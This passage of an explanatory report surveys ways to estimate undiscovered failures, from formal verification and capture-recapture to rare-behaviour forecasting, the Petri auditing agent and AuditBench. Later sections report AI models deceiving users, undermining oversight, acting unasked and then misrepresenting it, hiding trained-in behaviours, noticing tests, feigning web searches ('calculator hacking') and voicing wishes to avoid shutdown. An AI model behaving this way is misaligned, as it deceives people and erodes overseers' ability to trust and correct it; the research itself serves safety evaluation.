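A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one, as when we prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even. Formal verification applies the same idea to software. Engineers write down a property and a precise model of how the program runs, then prove that the property holds for every input the proof covers. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

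Formally verifying software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers already used for fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. Claude proved that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes.

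No amount of fuzzing could establish that. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need 38 million years to test them all. The proof covers all of them, along with causes of a crash that no programmer has thought of. If an unusual combination of 17 settings could corrupt the memory, the proof could not be completed. A proof therefore does protect against unforeseen failures of this kind.

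But the engineers still have to name the failure. A library that decodes images could pass with every picture upside down, because an upside-down picture isn't a crash. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger files or library functions that the 239 programs never call. EconoTimes also notes that the guarantees hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If the real chip behaves differently from the modelled one, the program may still crash.

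Engineers can extend the model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete program running as a Linux process on an x86 processor, a type that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. The proof applies to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. Each extension like this removes a place where an unforeseen failure could go undetected. But the model still has limits, and a proof about a processor's instructions doesn't cover a faulty power supply.

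These choices matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The programmer Alperen Keles is very optimistic about the technology, but points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

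### From software to the world

Some researchers want similar guarantees for what AI systems do outside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

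Their case against relying on tests is strong. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Their case compares this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

The household robot's specification might be that no child ever reaches the cellar stairs while the robot is working. If the world model includes the child, the door, the broken latch and the box, the verifier would reject the plan to move the box, even if nobody had noticed what the box was for. But if the engineers modelled only the living room and specified only that the robot never hits anyone, the same plan could pass with a valid proof.

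Dalrymple and colleagues know that the guarantee depends on the model. They require it to cover all future effects that are relevant to the specification, and they give a simple formula for its errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Someone also has to supply ε, which includes the chance that something nobody thought of will happen, and the proof carries that uncertainty into its result without reducing it.

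In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the world is too complicated for such proofs. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

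*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model can be inexact as long as it is broad enough to include whatever really happens. For example, engineers can prove that a machine is safe at any temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Similarly, they could let the child in the robot's world model walk anywhere at any moment, which would cover behaviour that no parent has ever seen. The paper also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer mode when they differ.

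This is a good answer to Dickson's point about precision, and it may cover many unforeseen causes. It works less well for things the model leaves out entirely. Engineers can be cautious about temperature because the model has a variable for it. If the model doesn't include the cellar door, they can't build in the same caution, and the monitor won't detect the door opening unless a sensor monitors it.

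Narrower specifications are more practical, but they again depend on lists. Replying to Dickson, one commenter pointed to proposals for machines that provably can't make certain pathogens from DNA. Someone would have to list those pathogens. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. But that also requires a list, and it gives up proof's one advantage, covering every cause of a listed failure at once.

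Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an outsider who reads the robot's world model can notice that it leaves out the house's cellar and point this out.

### Complete relative to a description

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, finds it odd that people call completeness in hazard analysis impossible. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (2016), a reply on an engineers' mailing list, he recommends that a team first list all the objects in the system, with all their properties and relations. This list gives the team a vocabulary for describing hazards, and a rigorous team can list every hazard the vocabulary can express and show that it has done so. The team then asks what the vocabulary leaves out.

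Suppose the vocabulary for the robot has three objects (robot, box and person) and three relations (touches, carries and blocks). Each relation can hold for six ordered pairs of objects, such as "robot touches person", so there are 18 possible statements, and a team can check them all. Adding "door" to the objects raises the total to 36, and the new statements include "box blocks door".

Ladkin is right that this is better than a team just feeling finished, because another person can check the 36 statements and find a missing one. Ladkin says the method works in practice and gives an example. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to find a gap in a hazard analysis from one of Leveson's books, and Ladkin's colleague Jan Sanders then found features that Jackson had missed. This is only one example, and it comes from people who use the method.

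Checking statements one at a time doesn't cover their combinations. Each of the 36 statements can be true or false, which gives about 69 billion combinations, including some that make no sense. A proof can cover them all at once if the team has specified which outcomes count as harm.

Ladkin's claim is compatible with the theoretical results because it concerns completeness relative to a description. Anthropic's proofs are complete in that sense for crashes of 239 programs on a modelled processor, and a probability model is complete for the outcomes in its set. The arguments don't rule out finishing such a list, but they show that a finished list isn't enough if the description leaves out something that matters.

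The team therefore depends on Ladkin's second question, about what the vocabulary leaves out, and has no comparable way to check the answer. Someone who knows the house could answer in seconds by mentioning the cellar, but an engineer who has never been there could check all 18 statements and find no reason to add a door.

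## Can the failures nobody has found be counted?

Engineers may be able to estimate how many failure modes a list is missing even if they can't name them. They have borrowed several of the methods ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they haven't seen.

### Comparing two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch 100, tag them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish have a tag, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the total, so the lake holds about 500 fish. This method is called capture-recapture. With two lists of failures, an entry on both is like a tagged fish caught again.

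Potts and colleagues used it to estimate that the London clinic had 190 risks. The SWIFT team had listed 61 risks and the HFMEA team 72. Counting each partial match as half, the researchers found 22.5 shared risks on the SWIFT list and 23 on the HFMEA list. The two counts differ because one entry sometimes corresponded to two on the other list, and their average is 22.75.

The HFMEA team had therefore found about 37% of the SWIFT team's risks. If it had also found 37% of all risks, the total would be 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. Chapman's formula, which Potts and colleagues used, adds one to each count to reduce a bias in small samples:

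total = (73 × 62) ÷ 23.75 − 1 ≈ 190

The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so neither team had found the other 80 or so.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match:

| Partial matches count as | Shared risks | Estimated total | Found by neither team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 16.5 | 258 | 141 |
| Half a match | 22.75 | 190 | 79 |
| A full match | 29 | 150 | 46 |

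Chance matters too. A standard 95% interval around the middle estimate runs from roughly 140 to 240.

The method also assumes that the teams work independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 100 easy failures, of which each team finds 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each team then lists 90 failures, and about 65 appear on both lists (64 easy and one hard). The simple formula gives an estimated total of 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125. Since the two lists contain 115 different failures, the teams would conclude that about ten are missing, when the real number is 85.

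When teams think alike, their lists overlap too much and look more complete than they are. If the system had another thousand failures that neither team could ever think of, the lists and the estimate would not change.

The clinic's two teams used the same diagram and facilitators, and Potts and colleagues acknowledge that what the facilitators heard in the first session may have influenced the second. Neither team mentioned that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record the patient carries, and both largely overlooked quality checks on the machine that measures clotting. These omissions could be among the estimated 80, so they don't prove that 190 is too low. But if the diagram led both teams to miss the same subjects, the true total is probably higher.

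The estimate could also be too high if SWIFT and HFMEA directed people towards different kinds of failure, or if the researchers missed some matches, because either would reduce the overlap.

Caseley and colleagues applied the same method to the two military contractors. Halfway through, the contractors had listed 56 different hazards between them, and the estimated total was 67.5. At the end they had listed 46, and the estimate was 46.9. The final figures suggest that only about one hazard was missing, but they are less reassuring because the estimated total is lower than the number of hazards listed at halfway. The second auditor may have matched entries more generously, or the contractors may have merged or dropped some hazards.

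Caseley and colleagues warn about another way to get a reassuring result. If one team lists 30 hazards and the other lists 20, all of which are on the first team's list, the estimated total is 30. The first list may be complete, or the second team may have found only the obvious hazards. The ministry still benefited from the comparison, because it could tell the winning contractor about hazards the contractor might have left out.

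### How often will something new happen?

Capture-recapture estimates how many failures remain undiscovered, but not how often they will occur. Eighty undiscovered failures could cause trouble every day or once in a century. The Good-Turing estimator instead estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while trying to break Enigma during the Second World War.

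Suppose a developer draws 1,000 chatbot conversations at random from real use, and reviewers label the main problem in each:

| Label | Conversations |
|---|---|
| No problem | 900 |
| False statement | 45 |
| Needless refusal | 23 |
| Flattery | 10 |
| Five other problems, seen twice each | 10 |
| Twelve other problems, seen once each | 12 |

The estimate uses only the kinds that occurred exactly once:

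missing mass ≈ 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2%

This works because a conversation in the sample would be new to someone who had read the other 999 only if its kind of problem occurred once. That is true of 12 of the 1,000 conversations, so the next conversation should have about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind of problem. In a service with a million conversations a day, about 12,000 a day would have a kind of problem the reviewers have never seen.

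*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) analyses how far off the estimate can be. The estimate's bias, its average error over many samples, is at most 1/*n*, or 0.1 percentage points here. The estimate from a single sample can be further off by chance. In the worst case, the mean squared error is about 0.62/*n*, or a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 conversations. For a sample like the one in the table, the paper's more detailed formula gives a typical error of about half a percentage point. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.1%.

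Later work, such as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), reduces the bias much further. But the bias was already small in this example, and most of the uncertainty comes from which conversations happened to be sampled.

Very small missing masses are harder to estimate. If no kind occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, although a new kind can still appear. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution. To tell a missing mass of one in a million from one in a hundred million, an engineer has to assume something about how common rare cases are.

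The estimate also depends on how the reviewers label problems. It drops to zero if they group the twelve problems that appeared only once under "other", and rises to 100% if they label conversations so finely that no two share a label.

### Paths through a program and rare patients

In software, a computer can do the labelling. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species. A fuzzer called AFL fed altered image files to libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images, and Böhme counted each distinct path through the program's code as a species.

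After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. Any crash would also have followed a new path, so the chance of a crash on the next input should be no higher than that. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

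Böhme also estimated the number of undiscovered paths, using a formula from ecology called Chao1. If *f*₁ species have occurred once and *f*₂ have occurred twice, then

undiscovered species ≈ *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

At 12 hours, *f*₁ was 447 and *f*₂ was 70, which gives an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered paths in addition to the 4,944 AFL had found, or nearly 6,400 in total. At 24 hours, the estimated total was about 5,200. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and seemed to have few left to find. The 12-hour estimate was therefore about 18% too high, and the 24-hour estimate was slightly too low.

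Böhme's forecasts of how much code the fuzzer AFL would reach were mostly within a percentage point of the result. In one case, Böhme extrapolated from the first ten minutes and forecast that AFL would have reached 71.7% of the code by minute 15, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way AFL adapts its inputs to what it has already found.

These estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate. They are also weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds one image that crashes the program can send it every time.

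*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from unseen cases to rare ones, since a machine learning model may need several examples of a situation to handle it well. Its measure is the probability of meeting a situation that has fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. With a threshold of five, this probability came to about 95% both for data from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis.

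The hospital figure means only that about 95% of the admissions in the sample had a diagnosis group with fewer than five cases, which is unsurprising with only 275 admissions and so many possible diagnoses. Pal and colleagues present the measure as a Good-Turing estimate, but they calculated their results directly from the observed frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. They did not test a model on the hospital data, so nobody knows whether one would have failed on the rare diagnoses.

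The figure also depends on how finely researchers divide the data. In a second set of motion data, Pal and colleagues started with 14 activities, such as walking, and split them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. This gave 78 situations and a larger blind spot. Because the figure changes with the categories, it is probably most useful for deciding where to collect more data, rather than as an overall safety score.

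### When the tests find nothing

A developer may have run many tests without seeing a single failure. If a failure has probability *p* in each test, it stays hidden through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, shows how to find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with such a result. Setting

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

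gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

That bound applies to one kind of failure chosen in advance, or to all failures together if none occurred. Painsky extended the rule to cover every unseen kind at once, even if nobody knows how many kinds exist. For the sample of 1,000 conversations above, Painsky's formula gives a bound of about 0.8%. The developer can be 95% confident that no single unseen kind of problem, including kinds nobody has imagined, accounts for more than that share of conversations, though all of them together could.

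The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the household robot makes 3,000 deliveries without an accident, 100 in each of 30 homes. If the deliveries were independent, the rule would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But whether a box holds a cellar door shut depends on the home, so 100 deliveries in the same home reveal little more about that failure than one. If one home in 100 has such a door, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 does. For failures that depend on the home, the tester has 30 trials and can say only that fewer than about 10% of homes have the problem. One delivery in each of 3,000 homes would be much better evidence.

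### One failure in a billion

The rule of three implies that demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a great deal of testing. To show that a flight control system fails on fewer than one in a billion ten-hour flights, engineers would need about 3 billion flights without a failure, or 3.4 million years of flying.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion by calculating how long engineers would wait for a single failure. At that failure rate, the average wait is about 1.14 million years for one copy of the system and 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once. They note that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

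They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they find them and extrapolate from the drop in the failure rate. In an experiment by two other researchers, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

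Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. At a tenth of a second per test, engineers would need about 16 days to check a system that receives one input a month. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, or at least 360,000 during a ten-hour flight.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 flights and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion flights. But separate teams of programmers, like the clinic's teams, can make the same mistakes, so the failures may not be independent. Engineers would again need an impractical amount of testing to show that the versions fail together rarely enough.

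Butler and Finelli's argument is convincing for aircraft and nuclear reactors. It matters less where people can tolerate more failures. An owner might accept a robot that drops a box once in 10,000 deliveries, and 30,000 deliveries without a drop would support that rate. Proofs also avoid the problem, within the limits of their models.

### Learning from near misses

The rule of three counts every passed test the same, but some passes are closer to failure than others. A chatbot's answers vary, so it may refuse one harmful request every time and answer another once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries each request once will probably see two refusals.

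In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this difference to forecast failures that had not yet occurred. They first chose a behaviour, such as explaining how to make a particular dangerous chemical, and generated many queries that might elicit it. For each query they estimated the "elicitation probability", the probability of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model.

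Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the worst one tends to get worse in a regular way. Jones and colleagues converted each probability *p* into a score,

score = −log(−log *p*)

and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries grows. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it.

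In a made-up example, the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (1 in 10⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴) chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
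|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 19 chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72%. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

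In another experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different standing instructions. The forecasts were fairly accurate again, though the model's answers may not reflect what it does in a longer task.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%, even though no single query reliably gets one.

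The results are encouraging for developers who already know which behaviour they fear. But the largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold at that scale but could not check it. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

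### What the numbers depend on

Good-Turing estimates, the rule of three and forecasts like these all require test cases that resemble real use, which can change after the test. Once people were asking ChatGPT for more personal advice, a random sample of earlier conversations would have underestimated how often flattery could do harm. Capture-recapture has a similar weakness, even though it doesn't use a sample of cases, because it assumes that the failures people list are representative of those they don't.

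Reviewers also have to recognise the failures they see. If they notice only one in ten, the rule of three's bound rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*, so 1,000 clean tests show a failure rate below 3% instead of 0.3%. If they notice none, the tests give no bound. For example, a reviewer who was charmed by a goblin in one of ChatGPT's answers would probably have labelled the conversation "no problem".

The methods differ in how much people must define beforehand. Jones and colleagues needed a named behaviour and a way to detect it. The rule of three needs a definition of failure, though it can be as broad as "someone gets hurt". Good-Turing leaves the most room for surprises, since reviewers can invent a new label when they see something odd, but they still need a rule for deciding when two cases are the same kind.

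None of these methods estimates how severe the unseen failures are. A missing mass of 1.2% could consist of odd metaphors or of instructions for making poison. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting situations by risk, and in their example walking has a weight of 0.2, climbing stairs 0.6 and falling 1. They set these weights by hand and call them illustrative. Nobody can choose a suitable weight for a failure that nobody has seen. The radiotherapy studies suggest that missed failures may be milder on average, but one of them could still be fatal.

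### What a safety report can claim

Car makers have to deal with failures nobody has found when they argue that a driver-assistance system is safe. ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that can arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as an emergency braking system mistaking a road sign for a car and braking hard on a motorway.

The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are safe. The manufacturer has to argue that the area of unknown unsafe scenarios is "sufficiently small". When testers discover such a scenario, it becomes a known unsafe one, and engineers can change the system or restrict its use. Manufacturers aim to shrink the unknown area as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", but they don't have to eliminate it.

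ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) replaced that text and has a separate clause on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the size of an area in the current standard represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A small area could therefore include one common and deadly scenario. The manufacturer has to use statistical testing to show that the risk is low enough.

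The standard leaves the details largely to the manufacturer. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give figures such as how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) discusses criteria that limit the probability of harm per hour, from which engineers can derive a target for testing. If the limit were one harmful event in 10 million hours, the rule of three would require 30 million hours without one. A thousand cars would have to drive day and night for more than three years to reach that total. If engineers changed the software in the meantime, the earlier hours would be evidence about a different system.

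This approach works reasonably well for cars because testers can recognise the danger even when they don't know the trigger. A test driver notices needless hard braking whether a road sign, a shadow or a plastic bag caused it. But a chatbot or a household robot may cause unfamiliar kinds of harm, which testers could fail to recognise.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the current standard also requires manufacturers to monitor cars after release and check whether their original estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Developers of other systems could do the same. If a chatbot's missing mass was estimated at 1.2% at release and reviewers later find new kinds of problem in 5% of conversations, either the original sample was poor or people have started using the chatbot differently.

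A report that says "we found no failures, so the robot is safe" claims too much. A more defensible version would be:

> We tested one delivery in each of 3,000 homes, chosen at random from our customers' homes. Afterwards, inspectors checked every room and found no injury and no new danger to a child. If they would have recognised any such danger, we are 95% confident that it arises in fewer than one in 1,000 deliveries in homes like these.

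A reader can question each part of this, for example whether customers with small children agreed to take part as often as others.

Some engineers want safety cases to list such doubts. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University proposed recording next to each claim every reason it might be false, and then trying to eliminate each reason with evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a related approach in which doubts that nobody can eliminate stay in the safety case, and someone has to justify accepting them.

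For the robot, one recorded doubt might be that few of the test homes had cellars, which the team could resolve by testing in more homes with cellars. Another might be that the inspectors overlooked a kind of danger they had never heard of. More deliveries with the same inspectors wouldn't resolve that doubt, so it should stay in the safety case, with an explanation of what would limit the harm if they had missed something.

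## Can open-ended or automated search find what experts do not think of?

Testers can look for unforeseen failures by trying far more situations than a team could write down. Language models make this much less work, because they can generate the situations, simulate the people in them and review the results. But the search still needs a way to tell failures from ordinary behaviour, which is harder to automate.

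### Recombining familiar things

A simple search takes lists of ordinary things and combines them. Orseau and colleagues propose "combinatorial questions", which vary the actors, objects, times and places in a scenario. HAZOP does something similar with guide words and properties, but a computer can fill in a much larger grid. For the household robot, a template might be "What could happen to this person if the robot moves this object in this room at this time of day?" With 10 people, 50 objects, 8 rooms and 4 times of day, the template produces

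10 × 50 × 8 × 4 = 16,000

questions. A team that spent a minute on each would need about 267 hours, so in practice a language model might answer them first and people would read only the most worrying answers.

This can reveal failures that nobody has listed, because people can list objects without knowing how they might be involved in a failure. One of the 16,000 questions is what could happen to a small child if the robot moves a box in the living room. But whoever answers it still has to think of the cellar. If the template also varied what the object is touching, with 20 possibilities including a door, one of the questions would point to the problem more directly, but there would be 320,000 of them.

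The method therefore takes its vocabulary from a list. A language model can lengthen that list with little effort and may add things an engineer would forget, though its additions will probably lean towards things people often write about.

### Tests that models write

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions. Their paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, describes 154 sets of questions about subjects such as political opinions and the desire for power. In the simplest version, the researchers described a behaviour and asked a model for yes-or-no questions that would reveal it. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100% of the answer labels.

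Some of the results were unexpected. Larger models, which usually do better on tests, were more likely to repeat a user's opinion and to give answers that expressed a desire to gain resources or preserve their goals. Training on human feedback, which is supposed to make models more helpful and less harmful, led to answers that expressed stronger views on gun rights and immigration and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. This work is one of the two exploratory benchmarks that Yu and colleagues identified.

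The researchers had chosen the subjects themselves, so the surprise was in the direction of the results. Writing a test had become so easy that they could include many subjects where they had no particular reason to expect a problem. But someone still had to name each subject, and probably nobody would have asked for a set of questions about goblins. The answers also show only what a model says about itself, which may differ from what it does during a task.

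### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that talks to the model under test, known as the target, and changes its approach according to the replies. Anthropic released a widely used one, Petri, in October 2025. As Anthropic describes it, Petri works in a loop:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to try. For example, a seed might put the target in charge of a company's accounts and let it discover a suspicious payment.
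2. An auditor model plays everyone and everything else. It sends messages, invents software tools for the target and makes up the results when the target uses them. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception.
4. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

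In the first release of Anthropic's *Petri*, researchers ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. They observed models deceiving people, undermining oversight, reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative and helping with misuse.

By January 2026 there were 181 seeds. Two auditor models ran each seed once, which gave 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored every conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models tested at the time. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. Researchers used that score to decide where to look, and learned from reading the transcripts that Grok 4 often did things nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

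These scores aren't failure rates, because they depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave. They can also fall because a model doesn't notice that chance. Many models recognise when they are being tested, so Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, and the rate at which Claude models showed this awareness fell by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but some had apparently overlooked the opportunities for misconduct, which now came later and among mundane material.

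Anthropic has since given Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the tool's results as neutral. Petri's third version can test a model with the same standing instructions and supporting software it has in real use. It also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth.

### The judge's list

An auditor can take a conversation almost anywhere, but the judge scores it against written instructions, so even an open-ended search may count only the kinds of failure those instructions describe.

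If a judge model checks simulated deliveries only for collisions, falls and dropped boxes, it will give a full score to a delivery that leaves the cellar door open, even if the search produces many such deliveries.

Petri depends on lists, and its developers are open about this. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes it as a tool for testing "concrete alignment hypotheses", with a judge that applies "a consistent rubric". Anthropic says that most of the work on new seeds goes into brainstorming possible behaviours and scenarios. Petri can explore an idea much more thoroughly than a person could, but the brainstorming has the same weaknesses as it does in a hospital. *ANCHOR* (2026), a later tool for auditing agents, uses real-world cases of misuse instead of invented scenarios. This makes the tests more realistic, but they still depend on a list of past cases.

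Designers can add a deliberately vague entry to the judge's instructions, such as Petri's score for how bizarre a transcript is. This probably helps detect strange behaviour, but many failures look as normal as a compliment or an open door.

### Audits with planted faults

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss something by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. For example, some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and others become much more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

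An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. The agent was told that the model had a planted behaviour, and it could make ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model had 16 runs with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a collection of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
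| Conversation and a technique that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue (the best tool) | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. Results depended on how the researchers trained the target. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a fault that was not planted.

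The Petri transcripts helped the investigator recognise some behaviours and hindered it with others. In 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, it recognised models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 without them. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's standard seeds cover a fairly narrow range of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. In runs where the investigator read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Like the students with the pruned fault tree, it paid too little attention to what the list left out.

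The investigator also misclassified unfamiliar behaviour under familiar categories. The Petri summaries for the increasingly cheerful models described their rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

One tool helped the investigator find a behaviour it had no reason to look for, by having the target model write what a user might say next. In ordinary conversation, the investigator rarely discovered that a model favoured Anthropic's researchers, because it would have had to pose as one. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which reflected its training. This clue, which no one had to suggest in advance, led the investigator to test how the target treated people from other companies. With the tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

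Success rates could well be lower in a real audit, because the researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, and such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident. The scoring also used a closed list, with one correct answer per model. The models had some oddities that nobody had planted, and an investigator that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would have failed the test.

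### Comparing a new model with the old one

Comparing an old model with a new one seems to avoid relying on the judge's list. A tester gives both models the same inputs and looks for differences, without deciding beforehand which differences matter. Real conversations are especially useful inputs because users bring up things no tester would think of.

OpenAI has tried automated search with ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying details. To test a new model, they cut off old conversations after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searched these answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the team could add any it found to a list. A grading model then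 counted how often each listed behaviour occurred. These counts served as forecasts, which the team checked after the release by repeating the counts on real traffic.

Replay largely prevents models from recognising a test. A model asked to sort conversations into tests and real use classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 99 to 100% of conventional evaluations.

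The audit also found a failure that was not on the list. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues say this was the only significant new kind of misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, and that their audit would have revealed it before release. But they ran the audit after release, and the behaviour was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence that the method would find other new failures.

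For GPT-5.4, the team forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. Four of them show how much the accuracy varied:

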